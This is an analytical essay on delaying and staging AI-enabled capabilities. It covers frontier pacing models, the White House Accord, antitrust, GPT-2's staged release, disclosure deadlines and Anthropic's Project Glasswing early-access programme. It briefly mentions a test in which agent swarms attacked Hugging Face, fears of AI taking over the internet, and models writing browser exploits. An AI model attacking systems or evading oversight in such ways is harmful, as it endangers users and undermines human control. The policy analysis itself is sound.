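A competitor that wants to delay a solution can put off looking for it, find it but not use it, or use it privately without releasing it. These kinds of delay have different drawbacks, and rivals can see some kinds more easily than others.

### Not looking, not using and not releasing

A laboratory that doesn't look for a solution has nothing for a spy to steal, and no rumour of its success can set rivals searching. But it also learns nothing about the danger, so a laboratory that never tests whether a code is weak can't warn the people who rely on that code.

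How much time a laboratory gains by not looking for a solution depends on who else is looking. Suppose four laboratories would each find the solution at a rate of 0.1 a month. If one stops looking, the average wait until somebody finds it grows from 2.5 months to 3.3, a gain of 25 days. If the other three each have a rate of only 0.01, the average wait grows from under eight months to 33 when the strongest laboratory stops. Not looking is therefore mostly useful to an actor that is far ahead, and only if somebody uses the time, for instance to replace the code.

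A holder that finds a solution but doesn't use it avoids provoking rivals, can still change its mind, and has time to test the solution and settle the rules for using it. However, it gives up the solution's benefits and still has to guard the secret. Rivals may also not believe it is holding back. For example, an intelligence agency that has stopped reading other people's messages looks the same from outside as one that reads them all. This kind of delay can calm a race only if outsiders can check it.

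Withholding a solution stops attackers from getting it from the holder, but defenders go without it too. The holder may still be using it, so rivals have as much reason to worry as before. If the solution is a safety method, outside researchers can't check it for mistakes. The delay is worthwhile while the holder privately helps defenders protect themselves. If nobody is fixing weaknesses in the meantime, defenders will be no better prepared when a rival makes the same discovery.

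Anthropic and OpenAI are both withholding their cryptographic methods. In late November 2026, Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later models, and it delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

### What has to happen during a delay

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models were then too weak to deceive anyone in interesting ways, so researchers would have had no good use for the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

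Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* can be used to calculate how much depends on that work. The paper models the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan takes both figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and uses them as illustrations.

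Some of the danger comes from training more powerful systems, and the rest comes from having powerful systems in use. A pause in training stops only the first part. The total hazard from the start of a pause onwards is

H = (h/σ) × (1 − exp(−σL)) + exp(−σL) × H₀

where L is the length of the pause in months, h is the monthly hazard from systems in use when it begins, σ is the rate at which safety research reduces danger (0.086 a month), and H₀ is the hazard that lay ahead without a pause. Adding any hazard from before the pause gives the total, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−total).

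Gan applies the formula to a 12-month pause at the start of the period and chooses σ so that the chance of catastrophe falls to 40%. The other results below use the same parameters for a pause that starts when capability is halfway to its final level and for pauses in which researchers learn nothing.

| When developers pause for 12 months | Safety research continues | Researchers learn nothing |
|---|---|---|
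| At the start | 40% | 76% |
| Halfway | 67% | 87% |

An idle pause is worse than no pause, and much worse if it comes late. Halfway through, the systems in use add about 5% a month to the hazard, compared with 0.2% at the start. Developers could avoid some of this added hazard by withdrawing their most dangerous systems as well as pausing training. The formula also assumes that computing power stays constant during the pause. In practice, chips would accumulate, and developers would move faster when they restarted.

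### When one laboratory holds back

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company's models need as they become more capable. It used to commit Anthropic to pause if the safeguards fell behind, but in February 2026 Anthropic dropped the unconditional form of that commitment. The company argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

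In Gan's model, one of three competing laboratories slows down and the other two respond. Each laboratory initially uses 50% of its computing power to make models more capable. The last column shows the slowing laboratory's chance of winning, calculated from the paper's rule that each month of lead multiplies a competitor's odds by about 1.08.

| Restrained laboratory's research share | Rivals' share | Catastrophe if one holds back | Catastrophe if all do | Its chance of winning |
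|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% | 33% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 19% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 14% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 1% |

These numbers partly support Anthropic's argument. One laboratory's restraint achieves less than a third of what the same restraint would achieve if everyone adopted it, and near-total restraint leaves the laboratory with almost no chance of leading the market. But cutting the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 57% is still a substantial reduction. The risk would fall by about 14 of those 18 percentage points even if the rivals didn't slow down at all, because the restrained laboratory would no longer add much danger of its own.

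Another reply is that every competitor can make the same argument. If three companies would each slow down only after the others did, none of them will. A company could break this deadlock by publishing a conditional promise that names the rivals who must join, the limit it would accept and the inspectors it would trust. It would be no worse off if the rivals refused.

Setting an example might also help. Participants in the race experiment seemed to copy their opponents' risk-taking, and in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a believable commitment by one firm slows the others. But in Gan's model, rivals respond to a little restraint by speeding up slightly if the prize for leading is small compared with what the companies would be worth anyway.

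The hope is that other companies will imitate a safety practice, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he says that when recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, other companies became much more interested in that practice. He gives no figures, and he has an interest in people believing the claim.

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Within hours, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, according to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026). But this example was easy to follow, because evaluators don't by themselves slow a company down.

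By then Amodei was convinced that AI companies were moving too fast. He said AI was speeding up the development of its own successors, and he pointed to a test in July during which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

The measures Anthropic has adopted by itself are small, as one would expect from a company that thinks restraint requiring real sacrifice has to be shared with others. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström finds the 14-day wait hardly worth discussing. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that runaway self-improvement would take six generations of models. The waits would then add up to a delay of at most 84 days, and probably less, since the previous model could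 keep working on capabilities during each wait. Amodei has proposed a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, which over six generations would add up to 12 to 18 months, at least close to the extra year or two he says researchers need.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning it. If every company slows down equally, the leader stays ahead. This is a good reason for somebody other than the leader to set the pace, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

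### Why hidden capabilities make joint pacing harder

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, examines two firms that choose how fast to advance towards a safety threshold that rises over time. A disaster would hit both firms. They can race forever only if the risk is low, and they find it harder to keep pacing themselves when they can hide their capabilities.

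Under such an agreement, a firm keeps to the slow pace because it expects cheating to make its rival speed up. Hidden progress weakens that threat, since the rival may not notice the cheating until the cheater has gained a useful lead. It also causes false alarms. If one firm suddenly releases an excellent model, the other can't tell whether its rival cheated or got lucky, and may go back to racing even though nobody has broken the agreement.

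A scarce solution is easy to hide, particularly if it is a short algorithm. In Gan's contest between three laboratories, a laboratory that cheats on a half-speed agreement for six months without being detected gains a three-month lead, which raises its chance of winning from 33% to about 39%. If its rivals notice within a month, the lead is two weeks and the chance is 34%. This difference is the main argument for putting evaluators inside companies before agreeing on a pace. An evaluator who sees training runs can notice a change in speed long before a new product reveals it.

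### What drives the race in Gan's model

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the month removes enough danger to make up for its cost. The laboratory's hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly cost of waiting for future income, κ is how strongly the market rewards an early arrival, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. With three laboratories, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month:

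- 0.25% is the ordinary cost of waiting.
- 0.5% arises because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger that its speed creates.
- 7.5% comes from the contest, since a laboratory that waits is more likely to lose the prize.

A rule that binds every laboratory removes the last two parts of the hurdle, because somebody still wins the prize and the laboratories together bear all the danger. The hurdle therefore falls to 0.25%.

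| Situation | Research share | Length of the period | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Separate choices, no reward for being early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The contest's share of the gap between racing and the common rule depends on which cause is removed first. If the reward for being early is removed first, 91% of the gap closes. If each laboratory first had to count all the danger it creates, the risk would fall to 33%, and removing the contest after that would close only 39% of the original gap. The average of the two figures is 65%. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, the average drops to 44%, so the contest is then the smaller cause.

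Gan partly assumes the contest's importance by supposing that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on research and then setting κ high enough to explain that share. The model also leaves out what customers gain from better AI, so it can't show that a research share of 0.06%, which is close to a halt, would be good for society. It is more useful for comparing policies than for choosing a speed.

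In this model, full and immediate publication would slow the race as much as a common rule does. No laboratory could get ahead, so none would gain from hurrying. Real publication is late and incomplete, and it reaches foreign rivals, so the result is a limiting case.

### What the White House Accord asks for

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Five of the companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) develop AI models, and the sixth, Nvidia, mainly sells chips to the others. The document is one page long. Each company undertakes to set up four layers of control:

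1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. It has no penalties, doesn't require the companies to publish audit results, and leaves open whether Congress should later turn the steps into law. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

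The accord does not limit how fast anybody develops AI, so each laboratory still gains as much as before from hurrying, and Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race. It could reduce the danger by getting laboratories to do more safety work. If every laboratory raised the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. The laboratories would also raise their research share from 50% to 75%, which offsets some of the gain. A common rule with the same safety share would bring the risk down to 4%.

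This is perhaps a little harsh on the accord. Gan doesn't model the auditors, and companies that want to agree on a pace later will need someone who can check that they keep to it. They could start with the accord's auditors, provided the auditors see research in progress as well as finished products.

### When a pause serves a state's own interest

An American agreement leaves out China, and critics of a slowdown usually say that China would overtake the United States. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* analyzes when two rival states would each prefer to stop developing superintelligence. In its model, racing carries a 15% risk of losing control, while pausing makes the technology safe. A state gains 1 if it wins safely, and both states lose C, which can be greater than 1, if control is lost.

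A simplified case shows the reasoning. Two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and a state that races is sure to beat one that pauses. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe victory, worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, it can expect

0.85 − 0.15C

This is less than 0.5 when C is above 2.33. A state that thinks losing control would be three times as bad as victory would be good should therefore pause if it is confident that its rival will pause too. If the loser would still get 0.3 from the winner's technology, the threshold for C falls to 1.33.

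But if the rival races, pausing in this example gives the rival the victory and leaves the 15% risk in place. Mutual racing is therefore also stable, and the states need trust or inspection to reach the better outcome. The paper calls this situation Trust and describes three others. In Preemption, both states race because they fear defeat more than disaster. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard tries to overtake it. Doubt about whether superintelligence is possible makes a pause easier, because the reward for taking the risk is less certain.

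The main factor is how bad leaders believe a loss of control would be. The paper argues that concern is rising and cites a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, but polls are weak evidence of what governments believe. Grech recounts that in September Trump rejected the case for slowing down and called its premise a "sick conspiracy". The White House has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. A hotline could help each side learn that the other also has accidents to worry about, though it wouldn't verify a pause.

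This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that pausing makes the technology safe. If no safety research were done during the pause, both states would face the same risk afterwards and would have gained only time.

### What competition law allows

A company is free to slow down on its own, but agreeing with rivals to do so could violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn agreements to fix prices or restrict output regardless of any benefits. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

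A promise by leading laboratories to train models more slowly looks like a restriction on output, since customers would wait longer for a better product. A safety defence may not succeed. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected one from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that it would lead to dangerous structures. Regulators should also be suspicious because in 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for agreeing to hold back pollution controls under cover of joint research, a case the companies settled.

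Agreements on safety standards carry less legal risk. Gan notes that under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, the Justice Department applies the rule of reason to qualifying joint research and to the development of standards. But the law firm Crowell & Moring has warned that the meetings promised in the White House Accord may raise antitrust concerns. Companies could lower the risk by not discussing prices, customers or release plans at such meetings.

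Amodei says some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks until the US government takes the lead. Their suspicion is reasonable, because an exemption broad enough to cover research speed could also permit an agreement that protects the leading firms from newcomers.

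A statute would avoid much of the problem. If the law made every frontier developer wait 60 days before using a new model to build the next one, the companies wouldn't have to agree with each other. The AI Futures Project has proposed a different rule, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Either rule would also bind companies that dislike the idea. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, observes that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg does not want to join a cartel of AI companies, and an exemption would not have changed his mind.

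### When to end a delay

The simplest way to end a delay is to set a date in advance. Everyone can check whether the date has passed, and it keeps a temporary delay from becoming permanent because nobody revisits it. But the date may arrive before the work is done. Fourteen days may be enough to run a planned set of tests on a new model, but researchers who find something alarming on the thirteenth day will need longer. A date works best as a deadline for deciding whether to end the delay, with a named person who can extend it but has to give reasons.

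The holder of a solution can tie the delay to its purpose by waiting for a defensive milestone. The holder of a code-breaking method could wait until the most important users have changed their codes, and the holder of a control method could wait until an outside team has tried and failed to break it. The holder should write the milestone down at the start and let somebody else judge whether defenders have reached it, because a company that profits from its secret will otherwise find reasons to move the milestone.

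A milestone can also take too long. With three rivals that each have a discovery rate of 0.1 a month, there is a 59% chance that at least one of them has the solution before a three-month repair programme finishes. Evidence that a rival has the solution should therefore be able to end a delay early. The right response depends on what the holder was delaying:

- If it wasn't looking for the solution, it now has reason to look, because defenders need to know how the attack works.
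- If it wasn't releasing the solution, it should tell defenders at once, even if that reveals some of the method.
- If it wasn't using the solution, a rival's discovery is no reason to start. Using a code-breaking method against others doesn't protect the holder's own messages.

The evidence for ending a delay has to be stronger than a rumour, because otherwise a rival could end the delay by bluffing. A working example, an attack that uses the method, or a confirmed report from an evaluator would be enough.

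Members of a joint delay should also decide in advance what they will do if an outsider catches up or one of them cheats. They usually have other options besides returning immediately to full speed. In Gan's model, a shared rule that limits the delay to 12 months still achieves about 40% of the risk reduction of a rule with no limit, so companies that fear a foreign rival could shorten their delay before they abandon it.

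## Staged release: setting the length of the defenders' head start

A delay makes defenders wait along with attackers. Staged release lets defenders start sooner, but the holder has to decide how much sooner. OpenAI faced that choice in 2019 with its language model GPT-2 and had to rely almost entirely on judgement.

### GPT-2 in four stages

In February 2019 OpenAI announced that GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, but it published only the smallest of four versions. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or fill social media with automated abuse. It released the other three over the next nine months.

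| Month in 2019 | Size of the new version | What else OpenAI released |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A paper and a blog post |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four versions |
| August | 774 million | A report on the first six months |
| November | 1.5 billion | A tool for detecting GPT-2's writing |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the gaps between releases gave OpenAI time to study each version of GPT-2 before releasing a more capable one. Four outside research groups also studied GPT-2 in partnership with OpenAI. The standard contract for early access required them to show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher.

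Some of the partners' findings were worrying. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell picked the best fake news stories from each version and asked people how credible they were. Readers found stories from the 355-million version credible about 66% of the time. For the two largest versions the figure was about 75%, close to the score for real *New York Times* articles.

OpenAI also watched online forums for signs of misuse. It found people discussing misuse but little sign that anyone was building tools for it, and the discussion had declined by May. These findings reassured the company, but they don't show that the staged release helped, because GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous. OpenAI acknowledged that it could see little of what state-backed groups were doing.

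Rowan Zellers and colleagues, who built a similar model called Grover, argued that holding back large text generators hurts defenders, because publishing them helps people detect machine-written text. Their largest model recognised Grover's writing with 92% accuracy. OpenAI's results only partly supported this argument. Its best detector was about 95% accurate on text from the largest GPT-2, and it used a model that doesn't generate text. Defenders needed samples of GPT-2's writing to build such a detector, but not GPT-2 itself.

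In August 2019 a group at Brown University published a model similar to OpenAI's, partly to show that they could. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also built a copy but decided not to publish it after talking with other researchers. OpenAI's lead had therefore lasted about six months, and OpenAI released its largest version three months later. Solaiman and colleagues admit that OpenAI didn't know before the announcement how quickly others would produce something similar, and could rarely find out afterwards how far they had got.

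### Why deadlines work for software flaws

Security researchers have much more experience with timing. Someone who finds a flaw in another organisation's software usually tells the vendor privately and publishes the details after a fixed period. This gives the vendor a limited head start on attackers.

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) analyses how much time a vendor should get to patch a flaw before the flaw is made public. In the paper's model, a public body sets this deadline, and the vendor then decides when to release its patch. Without a deadline, the vendor typically takes longer than is best for society, because its customers bear much of the harm. A deadline pushes it to work faster.

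An invented example shows why the best deadline is neither zero nor unlimited. Suppose finishing a patch in t weeks costs a vendor 100/t, so faster patches cost more. Until the patch is ready, users lose 1 per week while the flaw is secret and 16 per week once the details are public. The vendor bears a quarter of users' losses and picks the patch date that minimizes its own total cost.

| Deadline | Patch arrives | Cost of making the patch | Users' losses | Total |
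|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Week 20 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| 10 weeks | Week 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Immediate publication | Week 5 | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Ten weeks is the best deadline here. If attackers got better at finding flaws by themselves, so that a secret flaw cost users 4 a week, the best deadline would drop to five weeks. AI-assisted rediscovery is therefore a reason to shorten deadlines, at least where vendors can keep up. Arora and colleagues also find that a longer deadline doesn't always produce a better patch, and that the deadline should be shorter when some users can protect themselves without a patch.

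Google's flaw-hunting team, Project Zero, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If the vendor ships a patch in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install it. The team allows 14 extra days if a patch is nearly ready, but only seven days in total if attackers are already using the flaw. Google Project Zero (2019) explains that for more than a decade its researchers had let vendors set the timing, and that many fixes took over six months. By July 2025, vendors had fixed 96.9% of the flaws reported since February 2015 within the deadline or the 14-day extension. That figure is impressive, but Project Zero is assessing its own policy, and some vendors prioritize its reports over those without a deadline.

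Vendors also seem to use most of the time they get, as the model suggests they would. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a disclosure programme with a 120-day deadline. The median time from report to patch was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026.

In 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it publicly names the vendor and product within about a week of reporting a flaw, but gives no technical details (Willis, 2025). The team reasons that knowing a complex product contains a flaw hardly helps an attacker. This is probably less true now that an attacker can have many AI agents search a product, which used to take months of skilled work.

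### From disclosing flaws to releasing models

A disclosure deadline protects users only if attackers are unlikely to find the flaw before the deadline. If everyone can use the same flaw-finding model, attackers may find the flaw even if nobody publishes it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) therefore moves the decision about timing from the person who finds a flaw to the laboratory that builds the model. It analyses giving defenders early access to the model, which differs from OpenAI's approach of giving everyone a weaker version first.

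Their model is a game that lasts 48 rounds of one week each:

1. The laboratory picks a window of W weeks. Defenders get the new model immediately and attackers get it when the window closes. A window of zero is an ordinary public release. The laboratory can also withhold the model from both sides for all 48 weeks.
2. For each flaw, the defender has to find it, write a patch, test the patch and ship it. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it.
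3. Each week, each side attempts one step on one flaw. The chance of success depends on which AI model that side has, except that shipping a tested patch always succeeds.
4. An attacker with a working exploit can use it every week. The damage is 1 if no user has installed the patch, and shrinks as users install it.
5. Once a patch is out, an attacker can also compare the old and new software to locate the flaw, which skips the search.

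The laboratory chooses W to maximise

U(W) = u(W) − 0.05W

where u(W) is the defender's welfare. This is a negative number made up of the damage from attacks and a small cost for each step the defender takes. The 0.05 is the laboratory's cost for each week of delay, so 20 weeks of delay cost as much as one week of attacks on a completely unprotected flaw. Landolt and colleagues solve the game backwards from the last week, working out each side's best move at every point, and then compare all the possible windows.

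### Working out the timing

A step that succeeds with probability κ each week takes 1/κ weeks on average. With Claude Mythos Preview, either side has a 0.31 chance of finding a flaw in a given week, and an attacker who has found one has a 0.26 chance of finishing an exploit. The attacker therefore needs on average

1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 weeks

The defender's chances are 0.31 for writing a patch and 0.37 for testing it. Shipping takes one more week, so the defender needs

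1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10.2 weeks

The defender is better at its individual steps but has more of them, so the attacker finishes about three weeks earlier. If the attacker has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, its chance of finding the flaw falls to 0.22 and its chance of writing the exploit falls to 0.14. It then needs 11.7 weeks, and the defender ships first on average.

Chance can make the outcome for a single flaw very different from the average, though. The last column gives the probability, calculated from the same rates, that the attacker has an exploit for a given flaw before its patch ships.

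| Who has Mythos Preview | Exploit ready | Patch shipped | Attacker finishes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | 69% |
| Neither side | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | 58% |
| Defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | 45% |

A shipped patch doesn't protect users until they install it. In the model, the share of users who have installed it rises steadily over nine weeks, so on average users aren't fully safe until about week 19. If every step took exactly its average time, each flaw would cause as much damage as 7.6 weeks of full exposure when both sides have the new model, and 3.1 weeks when only the defender has it.

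The attacker's advantage is fairly new in these estimates. With the rates for GPT-4o, a much older model, a defender would ship a patch in about 35 weeks and an attacker would need about 39. By Opus 4.5 the attacker is slightly ahead, and the biggest change from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is in writing exploits. A better model helps the defender substantially only if the attacker doesn't have it too. When both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attack frequency in the full game rises from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's welfare hardly changes.

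### How long the window should be

With two flaws, the best window for releasing Mythos Preview is 24 weeks. Compared with a public release, this reduces attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27 and the defender's losses by 3.48, or about a quarter. The loss from the delay is 1.2.

That is a smaller improvement than the simple timing suggests. The attacker is sometimes lucky, and it can learn from the patch itself.

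Landolt and colleagues then checked whether errors in their estimated success rates would change the answer. For each of four successive model releases, they drew 150 random sets of rates around their estimates and solved the one-flaw version of the game again for each set. Early access for defenders was the best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws.

| New model | Previous model | Draws favouring early access | Median best window | Average time to ship a patch |
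|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | GPT-4o | 87% | 25 weeks | 21 weeks |
| Opus 4.5 | o4-mini | 85% | 19 weeks | 15 weeks |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 80% | 11 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | 95% | 12 weeks | 10 weeks |

The last column, calculated from the estimated rates, suggests that, as a rule of thumb, the best window for a single flaw is as long as a defender with the new model needs to ship a patch, give or take a few weeks. The window can close before everyone has installed the patch because attackers who get the new model then still need time to write an exploit. With Mythos Preview, they would take another 3.4 weeks on average to derive one from the patch, and more users would have installed the patch by then.

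### Where the numbers could be wrong

The success rates are estimates by the language model GPT-5.1, not measurements. GPT-5.1 played five experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, and converted benchmark results into weekly chances of success in each role. Because one model produced all five sets of estimates, they are likely to share its errors, so their spread probably understates the real uncertainty. The 80% to 95% result accounts for disagreement among the five sets but not for an error common to all of them.

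The game assumes that attackers take weeks on average to turn a public patch into an exploit, which already looks much too slow. Lbath and colleagues report that Mythos Preview has done it within hours for browser engines. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, has also built attacks on six Firefox releases from information that was public when each release came out. If attackers can do this routinely, users are in danger almost as soon as a patch appears, and withholding the newest model won't prevent it. Early access would still reduce the damage in the simple timing. Even if attackers had an exploit the moment the patch shipped, the damage would be 4.5, compared with 7.6 when both sides have the new model from the start.

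The defender's speed is easier to check. The next table takes the median repair times that Lbath and colleagues found in public records and adds the 3.2 weeks that Mythos Preview takes to find a flaw. The comparison is only rough because it mixes averages with medians.

| Defender | From report to patch | Total | Before an attacker with Mythos Preview (7.1 weeks)? | Before an attacker with Opus 4.6 (11.7 weeks)? |
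|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome in 2026, reports that credit AI | 16–26 days | 5.5–6.9 weeks | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome in 2026, all outside reports | 36–45 days | 8.4–9.7 weeks | No | Yes |
| Defender in *The Oracle's Gambit* | 49 days | 10.2 weeks | No | Yes |
| Vendors in the Zero Day Initiative | 96–119 days | 17–20 weeks | No | No |

A head start of one model generation therefore changes who finishes first only for defenders of moderate speed. Chrome's fastest repairs would beat attackers even without it. Slow vendors would still finish after attackers, but they would be exposed for about four and a half weeks less.

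Nine weeks is probably too short for installation. Landolt and colleagues took the figure from a report that software companies need 63 days on average to fix a known flaw in their systems. But in the game everyone has installed the patch after 63 days, so the average is about half that. If 63 days is the average and installation proceeds steadily, it takes 18 weeks to finish, and users aren't fully safe until about week 28.

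The game also models at most three software flaws, because the calculations grow very quickly as flaws are added. The best window doubles from 12 weeks to 24 when a second flaw is added, partly because each side can work on only one flaw a week. That pattern can't be extended to real software. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox, and at 12 weeks per flaw the window would last more than 60 years. Real defenders work on many flaws at once, until they run out of people to check and repair them.

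That limit may matter more than any factor in the game. Public records of new flaws rose from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. Lbath and colleagues found that outside maintainers had fixed only 5% to 26% of the reports they received in bulk, compared with 58% to 94% in programmes that sent a smaller, selected number. The programmes differ in other ways, but a longer window does little good if nobody reads the reports.

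The loss from delay is also an assumption. Landolt and colleagues chose 0.05 from the range in which the best window is neither zero nor the maximum, so the 24 weeks partly reflect that choice. They assume the loss is the same every week, but a company would lose little in the first few weeks if it needed them for testing anyway, and much more in a week when a competitor launched a rival product. Weekly losses that rose over time would favour a shorter window. The laboratory in the game also counts all of the defender's losses as its own, which a real company might not do.

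The analysis leaves out competition between laboratories, which may be its most serious omission. The open-weight model GLM 5.3 came out four months after Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's comparison, it built complete browser exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview. A 24-week window would have lost much of its value after about 17 weeks, when roughly three-quarters of users in the worked timing would have installed a patch. A 12-week window would have ended before GLM 5.3 came out. Other open-weight models arrived even earlier, including DeepSeek V4 on 24 April and GLM-5.2 on 16 June, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), which measures the effects of Project Glasswing.

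The game also assumes that attackers' speed depends on the model they have, but withholding a model won't slow attackers who are fast for other reasons. Attackers were getting faster well before AI agents could help them. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) presents data in which most of the fall in the time from disclosure to attack happened between 2018 and 2023. Lbath and colleagues find no clear further drop since 2023 in the US government's list of exploited flaws, although their figures stop in mid-July 2026.

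Early access may still be worthwhile, because the argument that defenders have more steps to complete, and so gain from starting first, doesn't depend on the panel's numbers. But the 168-day figure does, so a laboratory shouldn't copy it.

### Setting an actual window

A laboratory can replace most of the game's guesses with records of how long each important vendor took to fix its last fifty serious flaws and how long users took to install the patches. Suppose it takes three weeks to find the flaws, the vendor usually needs 15 weeks to patch them, and its users need another 10 to install the patches. That adds up to about 28 weeks. If the laboratory expects its exclusive period to end in 17 weeks, this vendor won't be ready, and a longer window won't help much once attackers can get an equivalent model elsewhere.

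The laboratory would do better to help the vendor work faster. It could send a tested patch with each report, pay for people to review the patches, and start with the flaws that would do the most harm. Automatic updates help with the last step, getting patches installed. In one comparison that Lbath and colleagues cite, silent updates reached half of the vulnerable machines in 27 days, while manual updates took 41.

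The window should have an end date that the defenders know in advance. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, defenders work equally hard however long the window is, but Arora and colleagues show why a vendor with more time may take longer. Project Zero's rules adapt easily to a model release. The laboratory could add two weeks for a patch that is almost finished and refuse an extension to a vendor that hasn't started. If attackers began using a flaw, the vendor would get days instead of months to fix it.

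The length of the head start also depends on who gets early access. Each additional partner can fix more software but could also leak the model or its findings. If each of 50 partners had a 1% chance of a leak during the window, the chance of at least one leak would be 39%. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with third parties because it has seen such arrangements lead to leaks and slower patches. A laboratory could begin with the few vendors whose software reaches the most people and add others once the first repairs have shipped. Vendors added later would get a shorter head start, so vendors that are slow to patch should be among the first included.

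## Judging a staged release by its results: Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried giving defenders this kind of head start in Project Glasswing, which it announced on 7 April 2026. Software makers publicly record many of the flaws they fix, so outsiders can check some of the results.

### Who received the model, and on what terms

Claude Mythos Preview became skilled at hacking because it got better at reasoning about code, not because Anthropic trained it specifically for hacking. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement, reports that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine. Another was in a line of code in video software that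 automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

The launch partners were Anthropic and eleven other American organisations, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. They could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software and in open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, but did not name them. It offered up to $100 million of free usage, gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. It did not plan to release the model to the public.

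In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The expansion brought the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), and Anthropic again declined to name the new organisations.

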